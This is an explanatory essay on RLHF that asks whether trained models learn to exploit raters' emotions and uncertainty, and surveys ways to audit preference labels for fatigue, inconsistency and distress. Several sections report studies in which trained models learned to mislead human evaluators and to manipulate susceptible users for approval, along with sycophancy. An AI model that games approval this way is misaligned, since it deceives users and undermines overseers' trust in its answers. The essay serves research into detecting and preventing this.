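# Whether trained models learn to detect and exploit raters' emotions and uncertainty

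## How raters' judgements become a training signal

A language model is first trained to continue text. Its developers then turn it into an assistant, partly by asking human raters which of its answers they prefer. The standard method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some raters are paid annotators, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training uses a rater's judgement in the same way even if the rater was tired, upset, rushed or unfamiliar with the subject. A model could therefore learn to win approval without giving better answers.

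A model might exploit raters in two ways, which discussions of this problem often conflate. In average exploitation, a model learns a style that pleases raters in general, such as a confident tone, and uses it on everybody. In targeted exploitation, a model infers something about a particular person from the conversation, such as that she is anxious and doubts herself, and changes its behaviour to win her approval. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, can arise either way. Only targeted exploitation requires information about the individual, so whether a model can learn it depends on whether training ever supplies that information.

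### From comparisons to a trained model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already contained the main parts of the method. People chose the best of four texts, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the language model was then trained to write text that the second model predicted people would prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used the same parts to turn GPT-3 into a general assistant called InstructGPT.

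Raters first compare answers to the same prompt. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each pair gives one preference label, which records little more than which answer the rater chose. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters at Anthropic mark how strongly they preferred an answer. The team then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so a strong preference counted the same as a fairly weak one.

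Next the developers fit a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score that stands in for human approval. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose a careful answer scores 1.35 and a breezy, confident one scores 0.50. The formula converts the gap of 0.85 into a probability of about 0.70, so about 70 raters in 100 should choose the careful answer. To fit the scores, developers start with the raters' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 70 raters out of 100 chose the careful answer, fitting moves the gap towards ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula depends only on the gap.

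The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater, so it treats every label as drawn from the same probability rule, no matter who gave it or what state they were in. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption about annotators as an idealized setting and examines how far real annotators meet it.

In the last step the language model, now called the policy, answers fresh prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater labels the answers at this stage: Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. A policy that chased the score alone could drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. For a prompt x and answers y, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

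E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. The number λ sets the price of moving. Its inverse, β = 1/λ, is the optimization pressure: how strongly training favours reward over staying close to home. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the letters, because Ouyang and colleagues write β for the penalty strength itself.)

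This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study sycophancy:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Practical algorithms only approximate this, but the exponential explains why a slight bias in the scores can produce a large change in behaviour when β is high.

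### Quality, approval and the proxy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three meanings of "reward" in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. True quality is what the developers want, such as a program that works. Human approval is the judgement of an actual rater with limited time. The learned proxy, usually a reward model, estimates that judgement automatically, and the policy is trained only against this proxy.

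In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average, that people had written without a time limit. Human evaluators in a pilot study checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers built a proxy that rewarded any program passing the two simplest tests in the set. The proxy's rewards correlated with human evaluators' judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness correlated with the human judgements at only 0.49.

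The proxy therefore predicted human approval better than correctness did. Reward models are trained to predict approval, so this counts as success, but it should make developers uneasy. Predicting raters more accurately brings the proxy closer to human approval without bringing approval any closer to quality. A very accurate reward model will reproduce the raters' shortcuts along with their good sense.

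Bai and colleagues found problems at both points. Their raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although the instructions told them to reward honesty, so their approval did not match the quality of the answers. In another case, the reward model strongly preferred a polished but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance. It is less clear whether the raters or the reward model caused that error. Researchers had written the bad answer by hand, and the reward model had trained only on text from models, so it may have misjudged what raters would choose. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the accuracy of reward models "a proxy for a proxy".

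### Four claims and the evidence each needs

A rater's bad mood can affect a model's behaviour only if several steps occur, and evidence that one step occurs does not show that the next one does.

A model can learn to exploit rater state only if that state affects the labels. Rater state means a passing condition while judging, such as tiredness, distress, haste or doubt, rather than a person's lasting views or background. To show its influence, researchers need to measure the condition and compare choices, for example by having the same people judge similar pairs when fresh and when tired. The effect must also consistently favour some style of answer, as it would if tired raters tended to choose whichever answer sounded sure of itself. If they only choose at random more often, the gaps between scores shrink and the reward model becomes less informative, but no style gains an advantage.

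The reward model is then fitted to votes that include that lean. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 raters chose the careful answer. If 40 of the 100 are now tired and choose it only 40% of the time, its total falls to 58 votes, and the fitted gap drops from 0.85 to 0.32. The data don't record why. Lambert lists the annotator's psychology and the rating interface among the many things that a reward model compresses into one number. In a large dataset, though, the effects of different raters' moods might cancel out. Researchers can test this directly by fitting reward models to labels gathered under different conditions and comparing their scores. They can also change an answer's tone while holding its correctness fixed, which shows whether tone affects the reward model's score, but not whether tired raters' votes caused the effect.

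Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. Most of what a reward model learns from averaging raters' judgements is therefore common to the raters. This reduces the concern about one annotator's quirks, but not about a weakness that nearly all of them share, and these raters were all contractors hired for a single project.

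The third claim is that the policy learns what works on average. Testing this requires comparing the policy before and after training, with real people judging its output, because a policy that exploits only its reward model may produce text that any human would reject. A rise in human approval with no matching rise in quality would establish average exploitation. Wen and colleagues sensibly add that the training should be ordinary, with no reward, data or prompt that researchers designed to bring out the bad behaviour. Otherwise, the experiment shows that a model can learn the behaviour but not whether ordinary training teaches it.

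The claim that the model detects and exploits an individual's emotions or uncertainty requires the most evidence. An experimenter would keep the question the same, change only the signs of the person's mood or doubt, and look for a change in the answer. But a gentler tone with someone in distress may just be good manners. To count as targeted exploitation, the change has to win approval while making the answer less accurate or its judgement less sound. The experimenter also has to trace the change to training on approval, since a model may already have learned from ordinary text how people talk to someone who is upset. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to detect a user's emotion, but its success wouldn't show that the model uses that information in choosing what to write.

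None of these claims requires the model to intend anything. Training raises the probability of answers that score well, whatever made them score well, and "exploit" describes the result. When Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour unintended, they mean that the developers did not intend it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for motives in the reasoning that their trained models wrote out before answering. This reasoning nearly always defended harmful answers as good for the user. The researchers acknowledge that it may not reflect the process that produced the answer, so it cannot settle whether the models meant to manipulate anyone. The behaviour can still be measured without knowing whether it was intended.

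### Who can be read

When a policy writes an answer, its only input is the prompt and any earlier conversation. Training can give it general information about raters, but information about the particular rater can come only from that text.

With paid annotation, the text usually contains no clues to the rater's state. Customers had written most of the prompts for the answers that OpenAI's contractors judged. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and gave each pair of answers to at least three independent annotators. A weary or anxious message in such data is a clue to the state of its writer, not of the person scoring the reply. Williams and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on these ratings cannot target one annotator's idiosyncrasies and can gain only from what works across the annotator population.

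The protection disappears when annotators write their own prompts, as Meta's did for *Llama 2* (2023). Bai and colleagues went further and had each worker hold a whole conversation, choosing between two replies at every turn, typically about four times. By the later turns, the text included the worker's own follow-up questions and the replies they had preferred. At one point roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, which seems few enough for their personal habits to affect the data.

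Users who rate their own chats are the raters most exposed to exploitation. The same person writes the prompts, reads the replies and rates them, and may well have told the model at length what is troubling her. Developers still have reason to want this feedback, because it is free and lets them tailor the product. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models trained on such feedback learned to single out susceptible users.

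Annotators' ratings can also depend on users' emotions. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted. A contractor who follows that instruction may well reward a soothing reply to a distressed message, because the writer would probably welcome it. The policy can then learn to adapt to people's emotions even though none of its raters were emotional themselves. After release, it might look just like a policy that had learned to respond to its raters' own emotions, so adaptation to mood alone is poor evidence of how a policy learned it.

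One remedy would be to forbid people from rating answers to their own prompts. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether to do this, and still considers it open in 2026. The practical obstacle is that a conversation has to continue in real time, which is hard if a stranger must choose each reply.

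### Where human labels enter in 2026

Human raters now supply only part of the training signal. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer directly. For open-ended tasks, developers also use AI models as judges. Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models, though professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal.

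Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how rewards are now produced. When a request includes a checkable constraint, such as a length limit, a program tests the answer and an AI judge confirms that it addresses the request. For open-ended conversation, the reward comes from a generative reward model, a language model that compares the policy's answer with a fixed alternative and returns a verdict. The prompts for this training came from public sources and were cut down to the user's first message, so they gave the policy almost no information about the people whose judgements shaped its reward.

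An early version of the recipe improved for a while and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Reflection AI regards fresh human labels on the newest answers as the only reliable way to detect that kind of divergence, and it collected them every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts. Five annotators judged each pair of answers. The team averaged the three judgements that agreed most, treated that average as the truth, and fitted both the reward model and the AI judge to it.

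## Checking labels for fatigue, indecision and distress

Averaging several votes, as Reflection AI does, reduces the effect of an occasional careless vote, but it doesn't show whether the same raters would vote the same way on another day. A stored label includes at most a timestamp and a rater ID, so developers have to infer a rater's state from patterns across many labels. They can repeat an item, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or follow one rater's labels through a session, and each check detects a different kind of problem.

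### Repeating an item

The simplest check is to give a rater the same comparison twice, far enough apart that she won't remember her first choice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. Where they had first called an answer "much better" they stood by it 74% of the time, and where they had called it "slightly better", 59%. (Moving to "about the same" counted as a change, so some of them may have lost a preference rather than reversed it.)

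How worrying is 68%? Suppose a rater picks her favoured answer with probability p each time. Two choices then match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which comes to 0.68 when p is 0.8. So the result is what we would see if everyone had a mild preference and followed it four times in five. It is also what we would see if people had firm preferences about 36% of the comparisons and tossed a coin over the other 64%. Even a third showing wouldn't settle it, since all three choices would match 52% of the time in both cases. The difference matters for training, because a mild preference carries information about the answers and a coin toss carries none.

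Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no real opinion but gives one anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It reflects something she cares about, but on another day something else may come to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF often treats both as settled preferences, and they searched two public datasets for signs of both.

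In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. That share is hard to interpret. Nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and a person who scores two different answers differently isn't being inconsistent. The paper's appendix also gives a rate of 55% for a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, but doesn't clearly explain how the two pools differ.

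The 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same are much better evidence. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could call balanced or evasive. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, like the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, like the reply about West. Four looked like slips, such as a good score for an answer that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These classes are interpretations. The researchers reasoned that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting, so they classed erratic scores for greetings as non-attitudes almost by definition. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the 57%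 they classed as non-attitudes is not an estimate of how often raters in general lack an opinion.

A developer can learn more about raters' state from repeated comparisons by showing each one early in a session and again near the end, then checking whether the changed answers lean in one direction. Suppose raters change their minds on 20 comparisons, 15 times towards the more confident answer and five times away from it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so tired raters may be favouring confident answers. Ten changes each way would suggest noise. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) includes a count of this kind. Two annotators judged whether a rhetorical habit in research papers was annoying, and on 80 hidden repeats they kept 61 and 67 of their labels. One of them changed a label to "annoying" three times and away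 from it four times, which gives no sign of a lean in either direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250. They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is rather few for judging an individual. With 20 repeats, someone whose true rate of agreement is 80% could easily score anywhere from the low 60s to the high 90s. The scheme is better suited to measuring a whole workforce.

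Showing raters the same item twice also doesn't reveal anything that affects their labels the same way both times. A rater who is exhausted both times can still be consistent, as can one who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting while her colleagues take it to mean informative.

### Rewording an item and swapping the answers

If two requests mean the same thing, a rater with a settled view should judge them alike. PluriHarms, the other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, contains ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. They picked out seven pairs of similar requests, for which 100 people had given a total of 673 paired ratings. In 240 of these (35.7%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers considered one request worse than the other in four of the seven pairs, so some of those gaps were justified.

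For the three pairs that they considered equivalent, 29% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating for the reactor pair fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the change in wording lowered ratings overall. A pair about reverse-engineering software had almost as many large individual differences, but they largely cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. A reward model trained on averages would learn the difference in the reactor ratings.

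Whether the requests were equivalent is debatable. A single researcher decided that they were, and ignoring an alarm is arguably not quite the same as disabling a shutdown. Rewording is also better at finding troublesome items than at finding distressed raters, because a rater in a bad mood may judge both versions equally harshly.

Swapping the order of two answers separates the effect of their quality from the effect of their position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second answer may have made a fresher impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers, as the researchers also suggest. Showing each pair in reverse to half the raters would have distinguished these explanations, because an advantage due to quality would move with the answer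 instead of staying with the second position. To look for tiredness, a developer could compare the second position's advantage early and late in a session.

Randomizing the order stops position from favouring any particular answer, but it doesn't recover the votes that were decided by position. If 30% of votes go to whichever answer is shown second and the rest split 70–30 on merit, the better answer gets 64% of the votes instead of 70%.

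The order of the questions can matter too. In an experiment from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came before one about offensive language, and in 39.3% when it came after. Some judgements are much steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. But rating similarity is closer to describing responses than to choosing a favourite, so this is only limited evidence that preference labels are steady.

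### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms shifted the results. If those raters were merely noisy, removing them would only have made the results more precise. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. In simulated panels of five that decided by majority vote whether each request was harmful, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

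This result, their most striking, depends on a different measure of inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they compared the spread of the person's ratings within the theme with the spread in random selections of that person's ratings. A high ratio counts as inconsistent. But one theme can include both mild and serious requests, and a careful rater who tells them apart will have a higher ratio than someone who rates everything in the theme at 100. So the filter may remove discerning people along with undecided ones, and it may favour severe raters for reasons unrelated to consistency. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. The choice of raters clearly matters on a panel of five, but this doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues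 leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and who are consistent on unambiguous items. Inconsistency also varies with the wording and the type of content, which pure carelessness would not explain. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so there is no obvious type of person to screen out. This is a fair answer to a sceptic who might blame a few careless workers and say that developers should dismiss them and write clearer instructions. It is weaker against temporary lapses, since a person can pass a check and lose focus later. An otherwise attentive person might also stop trying on items such as greetings.

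Neither analysis measured tiredness or mood, so neither dataset can show whether they affected the ratings. The ratings also differ from the labels in most RLHF data. People in PRISM scored individual answers and people in PluriHarms scored requests, whereas a reward model usually learns from choices between two answers. The more widely used preference datasets seldom have the same person judge the same item twice, which the repeat check requires. Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without the suspect labels, so the effect of those labels on a trained model is unknown.

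### Drift and runs of identical labels

A developer should be able to spot temporary lapses by plotting a rater's labels in the order she gave them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) does this for people who sorted small photographs into ten categories. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another, who passed eight of ten attention checks, was nearly perfect for most of the session, slipped in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because they drifted, so the examples show that drift happens but not how often.

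Most preference comparisons, unlike photographs, have no right answer, so a developer would have to plot something other than accuracy, such as how often a rater chooses the longer or more confident answer. The developer would also have to present the items in random order so that a batch of hard ones doesn't look like fatigue. The size of the time window matters as well. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator labelled two batches on different days. The rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each batch but much higher in the second. A single trend line across both would have suggested gradual souring.

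In the most detailed recent study of drift, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. After a training round, they worked through seven batches, and their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Runs of the same label also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, most consistently for two of the students. The researchers interpret the runs as a sign of "autopilot".

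Longer runs can have a duller cause. If labels follow one another at random, the average run length is about

1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the share of each label. With the shares in the finished dataset this comes to about 1.6, so some runs are to be expected from people who are wide awake. If the labels became 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive, the expected length would rise to nearly 1.8 without any autopilot. The right comparison is with a shuffled copy of the same person's labels from the same batch. Even a run that beats the shuffle need not mean fatigue. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that an annotator's label for one item depended on the items just before it.

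Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of disagreement in the Setswana study. The students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to under nine, but they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time they worked. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The longest delays came in the later batches, as end-of-term deadlines and exam preparation arrived. Tiredness, divided attention and changing standards could all have contributed, and students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may have been working side by side. The study is a good reason to keep timestamps, but it had three annotators and a different task, so it can't be used to estimate fatigue among raters who compare chatbot answers.

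Other work doesn't show fatigue building up as clearly. *Cascading Biases* (2022) looked for shortcuts, such as copying or answering too quickly, among people who wrote reading-comprehension questions. Their use of shortcuts barely correlated with how many items they had already completed. Practice may have offset tiredness, since both can grow as people complete more items.

One advantage of preference labels is that they can show when a rater has stopped reading. If the software randomly decides which answer goes on the left, a rater who is judging the answers should choose left and right in a sequence that looks like coin tosses. Ten lefts in a row would then be hard to explain by the answers' content. This check would miss a rater who reads every word but has grown impatient with caveats.

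No published study appears to directly measure fatigue in people choosing between model answers and track its effect on their choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions fatigue and annotator drift as sources of error in preference data but gives no measurements. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing annotators by mood and fatigue, but it simulates both. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker said that the mood of the day could decide whether a borderline tweet counted as hate speech, and another said they needed to leave the computer every half hour or so because the work was exhausting. These accounts make an effect on preference labels plausible but don't establish its size or direction.

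### The hypothesis of shared distress

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion immediately, validate it without conditions, mirror it, and stay with it before turning to practical advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity". The strain could come from violent or abusive material that the same workers label in other jobs, or from distressing prompts in preference work. Their evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no findings.

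The hypothesis deserves attention because ordinary quality control could miss the effect entirely. Suppose rested raters each choose a soothing answer over a practical one half the time, so any two of them agree half the time. If strain makes them all choose the soothing answer 70% of the time, agreement rises to 58% and the labels look more reliable. Filtering for agreement might make the labels worse. Wang and colleagues raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 by dropping outlying votes and contested tasks. That is reasonable when the outliers are careless, but in a strained workforce they could be the raters who are still unaffected. Testing the reward model on held-out labels wouldn't expose the problem either if the same workforce supplied them.

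In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain affects 20% of labels and moves them by 15 percentage points, so the overall preference moves by 3 points, which training can then enlarge. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift, even if every rater votes independently, because strain moves the votes in the same direction. Conditions that raters share also make the data less informative than the number of labels suggests. In another of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give only as much precision as about 48 independent raters. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF raters.

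The paper makes five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation rises steadily with their cumulative exposure to distressing content.
- The predicted style is strongest in models' answers about trauma, loneliness and loss, and weakest in answers to neutral questions.
- Models whose raters came from different populations and worked under different conditions differ most on prompts related to trauma, and least on neutral ones.
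- On distressing prompts, affected models validate far more than they redirect the user towards coping strategies or outside help.
- On prompts at the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support and away from stock refusals.

Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern models' answers, which could take the predicted form for many reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk themselves list deliberate design for emotional engagement, features such as voice, users who read feelings into a model's text, and system prompts or later training that change the model's manner. Their main comparison is with a model that has become warmer by the same amount on every kind of prompt. This seems too weak a test, since a model could also learn to be gentler with people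 in distress from ordinary text or from fully rested raters.

The first planned test is more modest. It would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and measure features such as how early validation appears and how much of it precedes any advice. The aim is to check whether the measurements are reliable and whether they distinguish between types of prompt and stages of training. The test would reveal less about people, because an AI judge, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in the middle stage. If the style grew stronger at that stage, the model might have picked it up from the judge, and the style's origin would remain unknown.

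Evidence about raters would have to come from their own labels. After allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis would gain support if preferences drifted as the recent share of disturbing prompts rose, and lose support if they stayed stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest experiments that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because they could retraumatize people. A company with timestamps and task histories could begin without adding any stress. It could insert the same emotional comparisons, unannounced, before and after the disturbing assignments its raters already receive, and give other raters the same repeats before and after neutral work.

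## Designing the rating task and handling disagreement

Once a check has found doubtful labels, a developer can redesign the task to produce fewer of them or decide how much weight to give those already collected. Knowing why raters disagree helps with both. When two raters disagree because they want different amounts of detail, both labels are informative, but a label from a rater who was in a hurry may not be.

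### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

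They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of a vague prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
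| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a risk justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a doubtful task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to decline | 20% | 0% |
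| Errors | Mistakes that some missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. That conclusion may be premature, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without asking the annotators, and none of their ten categories covers the annotator's condition. If an annotator picked the shorter answer because she wanted to go home, the disagreement would be counted under verbosity. Still, the study shows that a dissenting label often has a plausible reason, so developers shouldn't assume it is noise.

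Ordinary reward models make little use of this information. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when the annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. Even when most annotators had called a tie, the gap was 0.86. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner in 74% of the pairs where annotators had opposed strong preferences and 73% of the pairs where they agreed.

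### What a hidden variable does to the scores

In a dataset, a hurried rater's label looks the same as a careful rater's. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Its examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, and the criterion the annotator applied. Haste and tiredness also fit the definition, though the researchers didn't measure either.

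Suppose 100 people compare a confident wrong answer with a correct one. Sixty are in a hurry and slightly prefer the wrong answer, which is worth 1 to them, while the right one is worth 0. The other 40 check the facts. To them the right answer is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The average value of each answer across all 100 people is then

right answer: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

wrong answer: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

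By this measure the right answer is clearly better. But the labels record only that raters preferred the wrong answer 60–40, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts that split into a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in the wrong answer's favour. If the careful raters valued the right answer at 1,000 instead of 10, the labels and the gap would be the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman, Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters choose it over the alternatives:

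BC(a) = average over b of P(raters choose a over b)

With two answers, this is a majority vote, but adding a third can change which of the first two ranks higher. Suppose the third answer is correct but rambling. The hurried raters like it least, and the careful raters place it between the other two. All 100 people prefer the concise right answer to the rambling one, and 40 prefer it to the wrong one, so it gets 70% of the votes on average. The wrong answer gets 60% against each of the others. The reward model will therefore rank the concise right answer first, although 60 of the 100 people still choose the wrong one when comparing the two directly.

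So a score depends partly on which other answers the developer included. It can also reward tactical voting. If the hurried raters wanted the wrong answer to win, they could pretend to prefer the rambling answer to the concise one. That would cut the concise answer's average to 40% and put the wrong answer back in first place.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones. The review adds that the exact match between a reward model and Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to fit any set of scores. Real datasets cover few of the possible pairs, and a real reward model has to generalize from one prompt to another, so it only approximates the rule.

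Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Raters who only become more erratic when tired would nearly meet this condition, but raters who start to favor a confident tone would not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only comparisons will fail to recover the order of the averages in some cases, even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves limits on pairwise data, and one of its proofs draws on a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a negative result about voting. The developer therefore needs further information, such as how strongly each person feels.

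Numerical ratings would record how strongly each rater prefers an answer. If the 100 raters wrote down their 10s, 1s and 0s, fitting a model to those numbers by least squares would recover the averages of 4 and 0.6. But this assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and that each person uses the scale consistently. The average also isn't always the right target, because it lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh a large group with mild ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. We know which answer is correct in this example, but on a question of taste we would have nothing outside the ratings to judge whether the 40 should win.

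A cruder option is to ask raters how strong each preference is and drop the weak ones, as Bai and colleagues did. In the example, this removes all 60 hurried labels. The method would fail if a confident tone made hurried raters feel sure of their choices, since they would then report strong preferences.

### Learning a range of scores

The alternative that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the model estimates an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, then predicts

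P(raters choose A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A wide spread suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the labels.

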